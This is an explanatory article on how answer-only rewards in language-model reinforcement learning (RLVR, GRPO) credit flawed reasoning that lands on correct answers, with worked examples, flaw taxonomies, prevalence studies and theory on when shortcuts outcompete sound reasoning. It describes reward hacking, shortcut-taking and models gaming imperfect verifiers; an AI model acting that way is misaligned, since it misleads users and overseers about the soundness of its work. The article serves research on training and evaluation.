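# Reinforcement of flawed reasoning by correct-answer rewards in language model training

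## How a reward for the final answer trains a language model

Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On a hard problem, a current model first writes out its working, called the chain of thought, and then states an answer. Developers improve this working largely through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system makes an attempt, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In mathematics and programming, the score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own responses, using an automatic check to score them.

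The check does not examine the chain of thought, so a model can reach the right answer by making two errors that cancel, guessing, or skipping the hard step of an argument. This produces a flawed correct solution, a response whose final answer is right but whose reasoning is invalid or incomplete. Rewarding such a response during training makes all of it more likely, including the errors.

### Sampling responses and checking answers

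A training step starts from a problem with a known answer. For each token of the response, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so repeated attempts at the same problem come out differently. Each complete response is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per problem for the model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Guo, Yang and colleagues sampled 16 per problem for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a later DeepSeek model, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

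A program then checks each answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a model that has to add up all the prime numbers below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a text-matching rule extracts the number and compares it with 77. The rule checks the answer "regardless of how the model arrived at it". For code, the check is a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The team that coined the name RLVR, which included Lambert, first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards, but that phrase suggests a single reference answer, and a unit test can confirm many different correct programs.

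Reward rules used in practice often have a small extra part. Guo and colleagues added a format reward for placing the chain of thought between designated tags, and gave it the same weight as the accuracy reward. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is valid.

### From rewards to token probabilities

Let *x* be the problem, *y* a response of *T* tokens, *R*(*x*, *y*) its reward, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) the probability that a model with parameters θ writes *y*. Researchers call π<sub>θ</sub> the policy. Training looks for parameters that raise the average reward *J*(θ) over everything the model might write. No computer can sum over all possible responses, but a standard identity (the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm) turns the problem into an average over sampled ones. The probability of a response is the product of its token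 probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the result is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction to move the parameters to make token *y<sub>t</sub>* more likely after the text before it. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* that the training software computes this direction for every token and scales it by how good the outcome was. The reward has no index *t*, so the same number multiplies every term.

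A standard refinement in reinforcement learning assigns credit more precisely by dropping from each action's weight any rewards that came before it, since the action cannot have influenced them. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The refinement makes no difference with an outcome reward, because the only reward arrives after the last token, so every token is still weighted by the full reward.

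Gradients estimated from a handful of rollouts are noisy, and subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each rollout's reward reduces the noise. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so the baseline's contributions to the gradient cancel on average. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

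Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, takes its baseline from the group. For *G* rollouts with rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>G</sub>*, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. With outcome rewards, GRPO then gives every token in the rollout this same advantage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, record the point as a formal remark: the advantage of a token equals the advantage of the response and does not depend on the token's position.

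Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and the model drifts from the version that generated them. Clipping is one of two restraints that keep these updates from going too far. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is more than 1 + ε times as likely as it was at sampling time, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is less than 1 − ε times as likely. Lambert gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the usual range for ε in older setups and notes that clipping never activates if each whole batch is used for only a single update.

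The other restraint, a KL penalty, is optional. It lowers the objective as the model drifts from a reference model, usually the one it started from. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and only 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Lambert reports that many RLVR projects switch it off.

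Tokens with the same advantage can change in probability by different amounts. A token that the model already rated at 99% has almost no room to rise, while one at 10% can rise much more. Clipping and the KL penalty also act on each token separately, and the original GRPO formula divides by the length of the response, so a token in a long response carries less weight than one in a short response. None of these differences depends on whether the token belongs to a sound step.

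### Eight responses to one problem

Suppose a model attempts Lambert's prime-number problem eight times, with these results:

| Rollout | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | 77 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | Sound | 77 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | Leaves out 2 and 13, counts 15 as prime | 77 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | Lists all eight primes, slips in the last addition | 67 | 0 | −0.77 |
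| 5 | Counts 1 as prime | 78 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 6 | Leaves out 2 | 75 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 7 | Counts 9 as prime | 86 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 8 | Stops at 17 | 58 | 0 | −0.77 |

Three of eight answers are right, so the mean reward is 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.484. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The advantages add up to zero, as they always do under this formula. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.21 and −0.72 and the same pattern.)

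Rollout 3 reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Its list of primes leaves out 2 and 13 and includes 15, but 2 + 13 = 15, so the total is still correct. Each token in the false statement that 15 is prime gets an advantage of +1.29, the same as each token in the true statements in rollouts 1 and 2. Rollout 4 lists all eight primes and adds them correctly as far as 58, but then takes 58 + 19 to be 67. Every token in it gets −0.77, including those in its list of primes, which may match the list in rollouts 1 and 2 word for word.

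If the wording does match, the correct list still gets a larger total increase than the false one within this group. Two rollouts push it up by 1.29 each and one pushes it down by 0.77, for a total of +1.81, against +1.29 for the false list. But both totals are positive, so the update makes the model more likely to write either list and less likely to write the ones in rollouts 5 to 8.

How strongly rollout 3 is reinforced also depends on the other seven rollouts' answers, which have no bearing on the quality of its reasoning. If all eight rollouts had ended on 77, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the group would have made the false list neither more nor less likely. If only rollout 3 had ended on 77, its advantage would have been +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

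### Credit token by token

Before GRPO, developers mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which does give different tokens different advantages. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict at each point in a response how much reward is still to come. A token gets a positive advantage when the result is better than predicted. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

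DeepSeek also dropped PPO's value model because the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. This is especially true in long chains of thought, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first. The supplement also compares PPO with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the default value of one setting in most open-source code, but came close after careful tuning.

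It isn't clear that PPO would have avoided the problem in the example above, though. Its value model learns to predict the outcome reward, so even with a perfect value model, PPO would still credit an invalid step that makes the right answer more likely. Token-by-token credit helps identify which parts of a response led to the answer, but not whether those parts are valid. Other methods address validity by having a trained model score the individual steps.

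### Why the method spread

Training models by checking their answers is older than the name RLVR. Lambert traces it to work from 2022 and 2023 such as the "self-taught reasoner", which trained models on chains of thought that had led to right answers. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) then made it the standard approach.

Final-answer rewards appeal to developers largely because they are inexpensive. A text-matching rule or a unit test needs no human reader, and developers can apply it to as many rollouts as they can afford to sample. Guo and colleagues had another reason for using such a reward, the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They therefore based the accuracy reward only on the final answer, placed no constraints on the content of the reasoning, and skipped the usual first stage of training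 on worked examples.

GRPO originally used a trained reward model to score responses, in *DeepSeekMath*. For the reasoning tasks in DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues avoided trained reward models, both the kind that scores whole responses and the kind that scores steps. They had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking during large-scale training, meaning that the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. A fixed rule that compares two numbers gives the policy fewer ways to do this. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have required more computing power and complicated the training process.

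DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem. The model's responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although it was not rewarded for doing either. Other developers quickly followed. Lambert's table of notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025 has 26 entries, starting with DeepSeek-R1, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called the model "quite influential".

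Like the reward, an examination score of this kind counts final answers, so it gives little information about the steps in between. How training affects those steps depends first on whether the misplaced credit cancels over many samples. A model that takes 15 for a prime reaches 77 only if it also forgets 2 and 13, or makes some other error of the same size. On the sum of the primes below 16, the same belief would give 56 instead of 41, and training would make the belief less likely. The question is whether such corrections outweigh the lucky successes over thousands of problems. Some invalid shortcuts, however, lead to the right answer nearly every time, and more sampling does not correct those. They raise the separate question of whether a right answer is the right thing to reward.

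## Kinds of flawed reasoning behind correct answers, and how common they are

Researchers met this problem before language models wrote out their reasoning. In the 2010s, several groups trained systems to turn an English instruction into a short program, giving them only the program's correct result to learn from. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) describes a scene in which a man in a yellow hat has to move to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program picks out the person with the yellow hat and moves him next to the person in the blue shirt. A wrong program moves whoever is wearing a red shirt to position 1. Both programs produce the same result in this scene, so they earn the same reward. A system that learns the wrong one treats "yellow hat" as meaning "red shirt".

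Guu and colleagues called these spurious programs. In their dataset, an average of at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right result, and almost all of them misread the instruction. Short programs were more likely to be found at first, because a system that chooses each element at random is far more likely to complete a short program than a long one. Once the system is rewarded for a spurious program, it writes that program more often, which reinforces it further. If a spurious program starts out 100 times as likely as the correct one, about 99% of the update goes toward the spurious program, although both earn the same reward. Guu and colleagues added randomness to the search and spread credit more evenly over all programs with the right result. This raised accuracy in every part of the dataset, but spurious programs still received credit.

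In a chain of thought, a language model can also write several lines of invalid algebra and then a correct answer that does not follow from them. Programs, even spurious ones, do not have this kind of error because their output follows from their instructions.

### Six kinds of flaw

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws they found in one small model, Qwen3-4B. They had trained it with an outcome reward. The model wrote four responses to each of 170 competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked the responses and refined the list. The result has six categories:

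| Kind of flaw | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralizing from a few cases | 21 | Checks that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then states it for every *n* |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 15 | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |
| Unchecked precondition | 34 | Divides by *x* without ruling out zero; the solution happens to be *x* = 2 |
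| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Jump to the answer ("miracle step") | 21 | After some confused steps, writes *x* = 1003 with no derivation |

Coincidences can be harder to spot than the one with 16/64. In one problem, a point goes through six rounds of the same three steps: a reflection in the horizontal axis, a move up two units, and a reflection in the vertical axis. The problem gives the final point and asks for the starting point. The model counted each step as a whole round, so it went back two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct because two rounds return any point to where it began, and so do six.

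Over many problems, an outcome reward would soon discourage cancelling matching digits in a fraction, because this gives the wrong answer for almost all fractions. But it would seldom penalize dividing by *x* without first ruling out *x* = 0.

Researchers also define "flawed" differently. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, used four categories (leaps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts) and let annotators disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. Mang and colleagues counted such errors, but not mistakes that the model later corrected. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions that follow from written rules, applies a stricter standard. It counts a correct decision as incompletely supported if the response leaves out a required check, even when every step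 in the response is correct. Percentages from these studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### Jumps to the answer

In a jump, one of the six kinds of flaw, the model gives an answer that doesn't follow from its earlier steps. In one example from the instructions that Mang and colleagues gave their automatic grader, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and on the next line gives *x* = 73, which is correct.

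To find out where such answers come from, the team made the model answer without reasoning and checked whether the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for each problem. The right answer was there for 83% of the problems with jumps and 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. Across the study's four problem sets, the figure ranged from 33% to 73%.

The team concluded that the model had probably memorized some of the answers from its original training text and could recall them without being able to reconstruct the derivations. They considered three other explanations. Blind guessing would do much worse, because answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Rough estimation should fail more often on olympiad problems, whose answers include formulas and functions,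 yet the model did about as well on those. The team also thought it unlikely that the problems were simple enough to solve without written steps, because even with reasoning the model solved fewer than 20% of the problems in the hardest sets on its first attempt.

That last argument is weak. A jump enters the data only if the model reached the right answer, so the problems with jumps may well be easier than average for it. The model may also do part of a calculation without writing it down. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorization is a correlation and that the other explanations may contribute. The taxonomy contains only 21 jumps, too few to measure the difference between 83% and 63% precisely. A stronger test would compare problems published before and after the model's training text was collected.

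Models can also skip the hard part of a problem without having seen the answer. The research group Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 chains of thought by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, on FrontierMath, a largely private set of very difficult problems. Thirteen of the chains of thought ended in a right answer. In one of these, the model explored the problem informally, formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. A substantial minority of the thirteen involved some guesswork of this kind, which Epoch AI calls "cheesing". The mathematicians judged that the model's ability went beyond memorization, since it often found relevant theorems even when the problem's author had deliberately hidden which ones applied.

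Jumps fell by 71% when Mang and colleagues trained the same model with grading rubrics instead of an outcome reward.

### How common flawed correct solutions are

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading 2025 models on 32 problems, with one response per problem. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. In a geometry problem about two rectangles, every model failed to account for the different possible orders of four points on a line. In a problem about a triangle of numbers, Gemini and Claude inferred without proof that a quantity repeated forever because it had the same value at positions 1 and 21.

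These rates, from 14% to 48%, come from 32 problems that the team chose because its own small model had reached the right answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, but always with a flawed solution. Each problem therefore has a shortcut to the answer, and a sound solution is hard to find. The results show that stronger models take such shortcuts too, but are weak evidence of how often they do so on other mathematics problems.

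On its ordinary mix of problems, the small model gave 403 right answers, of which annotators judged 152 (38%) flawed. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had reported a much lower rate, estimating from a sample of a model's right answers on the MATH problems that 8% had incorrect or incomplete reasoning. The figure was below 5% at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 30% at the hardest. Wang and colleagues also found that the flawed share rose with difficulty.

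Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this rise. Suppose sound reasoning always gives the right answer and flawed reasoning gives it 5% of the time. If a model reasons soundly on 90% of its attempts at an easy problem, only about 0.6% of its right answers come from flawed reasoning. If it reasons soundly on 10% of its attempts at a hard problem, the share is 31%, even though flawed reasoning succeeds at the same 5% rate. Groups in which every answer is right give GRPO no learning signal, so a benchmark average that includes many easy problems probably understates the share of reinforced responses with flawed reasoning.

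Repeated sampling makes correct answers with flawed reasoning more visible. The common measure pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* responses has the right answer, even by luck. In 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the small model trained by Mang and colleagues reached the right answer at least once on 58% of the problems, but produced a solution that Gemini judged sound on only 27%.

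Other measurements avoid the selection in the 32-problem test. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had models write full solutions to 112 competition problems from 2025. Former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad and national finalists graded the solutions that reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy on final answers alone, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

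More recent models can do better. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) counted a problem as solved only if the answer was right and an automatic grader found the written solution complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met both conditions on 93.4% of 382 competition problems, so by the grader's standard, at most 6.6% of its solutions paired a right answer with incomplete reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro met both conditions on 60.7%, but the remaining 39.3% includes wrong answers as well as incomplete solutions, so it does not show how often a right answer came with flawed reasoning.

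Some differences between models come from how much they write. When Petrov and colleagues asked for very short solutions, the median drop in accuracy was 10.9 percentage points, because models skipped critical steps or stated them without proof. The annotators in the 32-problem test also noted that o4-mini wrote very little, which may have contributed to its high rate.

### How the answer format affects lucky hits

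The fewer answers a question allows, the more often flawed reasoning will land on the right one. Multiple-choice questions are the extreme case, and developers use them in RLVR because they are plentiful and easy to check. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance of a lucky hit as

$$\Pr[\text{right answer}\mid\text{flawed reasoning}]=(1-\lambda)\,s+\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

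where *n* is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The term *s* is the chance that the model prefers the right option for some other bad reason, for instance because the wrong options (known as distractors) look implausible.

With pure guessing, λ is 1 and the chance is 50% for two options, 25% for four and 10% for ten. Adding options helps less when the distractors are weak. If λ is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, going from four options to ten lowers the chance only from 52.5% to 45%. Keeping four options but writing stronger distractors that reduce *s* to 0.2 lowers the chance from 52.5% to 22.5%.

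The team measured both effects on responses from two small models. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge the reasoning, and people verified its judgments. Increasing the number of answer options from two to ten cut the rate of correct solutions with flawed reasoning from 24.1% to 9.5% on a general exam set. Better distractors cut the rate from 26.0% to 11.0% on medical questions.

The quality of the distractors (wrong options) also affected what the models learned. In one experiment, the team trained models on two-option questions and varied only the distractor. Llama-3.1-8B reached 53.2% accuracy when trained with the distractors it chose most often, and 49.4% with those it chose least often. Qwen2-7B reached 47.0% and 39.9%, respectively. With weak distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt and wrote shorter responses, which suggests that they were skipping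 the reasoning.

Guo, Ge and colleagues therefore developed a procedure that repeatedly replaces the weakest distractor with a new one that the model chooses more often. Training on the revised questions instead of the originals raised average accuracy on five medical tests from 40.9% to 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 49.5% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. New distractors have to be checked, because sometimes one is the right answer under another name, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". Other developers have dropped multiple-choice questions or rewritten them as open-ended ones.

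Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness as two-option ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, and much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. Even a numerical answer can be correct despite an error in the reasoning. Some competition problems ask for a probability as a fraction *m*/*n*, but only the sum *m* + *n* is graded. If the correct probability is 7/22, a model that gets 9/20 is still marked correct, since both sums are 29.

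### Errors in judging the reasoning

All these rates depend on human or model judgments of whether the reasoning is sound. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had graded. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904 and *p* is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a flaw in the proof. The true error rate could be higher because, contrary to the independence assumption, a flaw subtle enough to escape one judge is more likely to escape the other.

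Large studies need automatic judges, which vary widely in accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two open models were poor at detecting flawed reasoning in solutions with correct answers. On a test set of 292 proofs from Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 61.4%. Since 36% of the proofs were correct, a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%.

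An automated judge with a good overall score can still misestimate the share of solutions that are flawed. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments with those of their annotators. Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that the annotators had marked as flawed, but it also flagged 93 that they considered sound, so about a quarter of its 388 flags were false alarms. Its reported precision of 98.1% is the share of solutions it passed that the annotators also passed. For the model trained on final answers alone, the flawed share is 38% according to the annotators and 46% according to Gemini.

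Automatic graders can agree closely with experts on scores, but how many proofs count as sound still depends on the pass mark. The proof grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) correlates with expert scores at 0.93 to 0.96. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), where experts graded university-level proofs, models often averaged around 0.88 out of 1 in mathematical analysis, just under the 0.9 needed to pass. A slightly lower threshold would count many of these "almost correct" proofs as sound. One set of grading instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) is stricter, failing a solution for a single missing case or for using a theorem without checking its conditions.

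Graders also often see only the finished solution, because companies such as OpenAI usually keep the raw chain of thought private. The model may have guessed the answer in its chain of thought and then written a tidy proof, or it may have worked through steps that a terse proof leaves out. The reward in training applies to both the chain of thought and the finished solution.

Models have particular trouble judging their own work. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models grade their own and one another's proofs, and three were less accurate on their own proofs. When grading its own proofs, o3 was right only 76.9% of the time.

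## Whether flawed steps are reinforced on average

Whether training makes a flawed step more common depends on the net credit the step receives over many responses. Researchers have worked this out for single tokens and for whole chains of thought. Their results are fairly reassuring, but they assume conditions that do not hold for every problem.

### What a token earns over many samples

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, start from the chance that the model will end on the right answer, given what it has written so far. Call this chance *q<sub>t</sub>* just before token *t* and *q*<sub>*t*+1</sub> just after it. Once the response is complete, the answer is fixed and the chance equals the reward, 1 or 0. The reward minus the starting chance is therefore the sum of all the changes along the way:

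$$R-q_1=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(q_{t+1}-q_t)$$

An outcome reward credits every token with this whole sum. For any one token, though, most of the sum cancels on average. The changes after the token average zero, because *q*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is already an average over everything the model might write next. The changes before it depend only on earlier text, so they cancel for the same reason that a baseline does. Only the token's own change is left:

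$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-q_1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[(q_{t+1}-q_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

In large groups, GRPO gives the same result divided by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. In smaller groups, the mean and standard deviation are estimates with an error of order 1/√*G*. The proof leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

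The response that added up the primes below 20 left out 2 and 13 and counted 15, but still reached the correct total of 77. Suppose the model starts with a 40% chance of reaching 77. When it begins its list with 3 instead of 2, the chance drops to 4%. After 11 it writes 15 instead of 13, which makes up for the missing 2, and the chance rises to 90%. Adding the numbers correctly raises it to 100%. The changes are −36, +86 and +10 percentage points, which add up to +60. In this one rollout, every token gets credit for the full +60. Over many rollouts, training discourages starting the list with 3. It also discourages writing 15 after 11 in a list that starts with 2, because that makes the total wrong. But in a list that lacks the 2, writing 15 raises the chance of a correct answer more than any other step in the response, so training encourages it.

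Uniform credit causes two separate problems. First, a single rollout rewards the bad start along with everything else, but this is noise that more samples correct. Second, the averaged credit measures how much a step helps the model reach the right answer rather than whether the step is valid, and more samples only make that measurement more precise.

The noise averages out faster for steps that recur more often. In Chen and colleagues' update formula, a token receives credit only from rollouts in which it follows exactly the same text. Two long chains of thought seldom stay identical past the first few lines, so most steps occur only once in a group. The noise then has to average out across different wordings and problems, through the parameters they share.

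### Sound and flawed chains as two classes

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, ask the same question about whole chains of thought. They call a chain correct (here, sound) if it is logically accurate and complete, and treat all others as flawed. Let *p* be the share of sound chains among the model's responses to a problem, α the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. Their main assumption, logical coherence, is that α is greater than β. They argue that this holds because models acquire a strong sense of logic from their original training text. They also assume that the group of responses is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

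The mean reward is then

$$\mu=p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$$

and, since each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation σ is the square root of μ(1 − μ). Sound chains have an average reward of α, so their average advantage is (α − μ)/σ. For flawed chains it is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting the formula for μ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{flawed}]=\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

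If α is greater than β, the first of these is positive and the second negative.

Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its responses, and that sound responses reach the correct answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30%. The mean reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation is about 0.494. Sound responses get an average advantage of +0.97 and flawed ones −0.24. But a flawed response with the correct answer still gets +1.18, the same as a sound response with the correct answer.

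Out of 100 such responses, 42 end in the right answer, and 24 of those 42 (about 57%) contain flawed reasoning. That share is larger than the 20% to 40% that *FAPO* (2025), which proposes a penalty for right answers reached by flawed reasoning, found in various models before reinforcement learning. Flawed responses still have a negative average advantage because another 56 of them end in a wrong answer and receive −0.85 each. Their advantages vary so much that it takes about 60 flawed responses before the average lies two standard errors below zero.

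Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound chains rises steadily. They also expect α to rise and β to fall during training, which would widen the gap between them and speed up the improvement. Their own training runs broadly fit these predictions.

The derivation, however, works for any trait that divides responses into two classes, and the class that is more often right gets the positive advantage. Wen and colleagues themselves replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew during training, and suggest that this may also be why models overthink simple problems. The theorem therefore shows that training favours soundness to the extent that soundness predicts a right answer.

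Assuming that α exceeds β is equivalent to assuming that sound chains are more common among right answers than among all answers, which is easier to test. In the example, sound chains make up 43% of right answers and 20% of all answers. Many studies of flawed reasoning grade only responses with right answers, so they can show that flaws are common there but not whether training makes flaws more or less common.

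### A shortcut that beats sound reasoning

β is an average over every kind of flawed chain, and some kinds can succeed much more often than others. Suppose that in the example above, 10% of all responses use a shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time. For β to remain 30%, the other flawed chains must succeed about 21% of the time, and the mean reward is still 0.42.

| Kind of chain | Share of responses | Right answers | Average advantage |
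|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 90% | +0.97 |
| Flawed, all kinds | 80% | 30% | −0.24 |
| Flawed, using the shortcut | 10% | 95% | +1.07 |
| Flawed, other | 70% | 21% | −0.43 |

The theorem still holds, and flawed chains as a class still become less likely. But the shortcut gets more credit than sound reasoning. At first, the shortcut and sound reasoning both become more common at the expense of the other flawed chains. As those disappear, the shortcut makes up more of the flawed class and β rises, contrary to what Wen and colleagues expect. Once the shortcut accounts for more than about 93% of flawed chains, β exceeds α, so training has caused a condition that held at the start to fail.

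The 90% success rate for sound reasoning covers all attempts at a valid method, including those with mistakes, because a model has to choose an approach before it knows whether it will make one. Under the strict definition, which counts only chains without any error, α should be close to 1, apart from slips such as a badly formatted result, and no shortcut could beat it. A valid method with 20 steps, each carried out correctly 99.5% of the time, gives a fully correct derivation in 90% of attempts. With 60 steps, the figure is 74%. A one-step shortcut that works 95% of the time succeeds more often in both cases, and its lead grows with the length of the valid method. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tasks with an imperfect checker, where models found the general rule when the task was simple and turned to shortcuts as it became more complex.

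A shortcut has to succeed across the training problems, because the same parameters produce the responses to all of them, and shortcuts succeed more often on some sets of problems than on others. The formula of Guo, Ge and colleagues gives a β, the probability that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, of 0.65 for a two-option multiple-choice question with half the weight on random guessing and an 80% preference for the right option. Training would then favor flawed reasoning over a valid method that succeeds on 60% of attempts.

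Logic puzzles can have the same problem. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes GRPO training on ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles, with a reward for the correct answer and a small one for the format. On the hard subset, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the reasoning often contained invalid steps. With so few wrong answers, flawed chains must have succeeded nearly as often as sound ones. If half the chains were flawed, for instance, at least 83% of those must have reached the right answer.

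Wen and colleagues acknowledge that logical coherence "may not always hold, potentially leading to the reinforcement of incorrect CoTs" (chains of thought). A model may have picked up a false habit from its original training text, and if that habit happens to produce right answers, later training would strengthen it. They think such cases may need other techniques, such as human feedback or guidance from responses the model did not write itself. They also use the idea to explain why DeepSeek's method worked poorly on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, for which *p*, α and β may all have started out too unfavourable.

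### How a step's value depends on the other steps

Training can make sound chains rarer even if they have the higher success rate on every problem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) proves this for a simplified model that chooses one operation at each step. For each choice, the paper takes the ratio of the chance of success if the model makes that choice to the chance if it does not. Training makes the choice more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

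In their counterexample, the prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt and "2, 2" only after 1. Writing 1 twice is therefore the correct strategy, while writing 2 twice is a flawed one that succeeds half the time.

Suppose the model writes 1 with a probability of 20% at each step, regardless of what came before. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds only if the second is also 1, which happens 20% of the time. If its first digit is 2, it writes a second 2 in 80% of cases, and the prompt fits that answer in half of those, so it succeeds 40% of the time. The same rates apply to the second digit. Training therefore makes 1 less likely at both steps, until the model always writes "2, 2" and succeeds half the time. If the initial probability of writing 1 is above one third, the model instead learns the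 correct strategy of writing "1, 1" and always succeeds.

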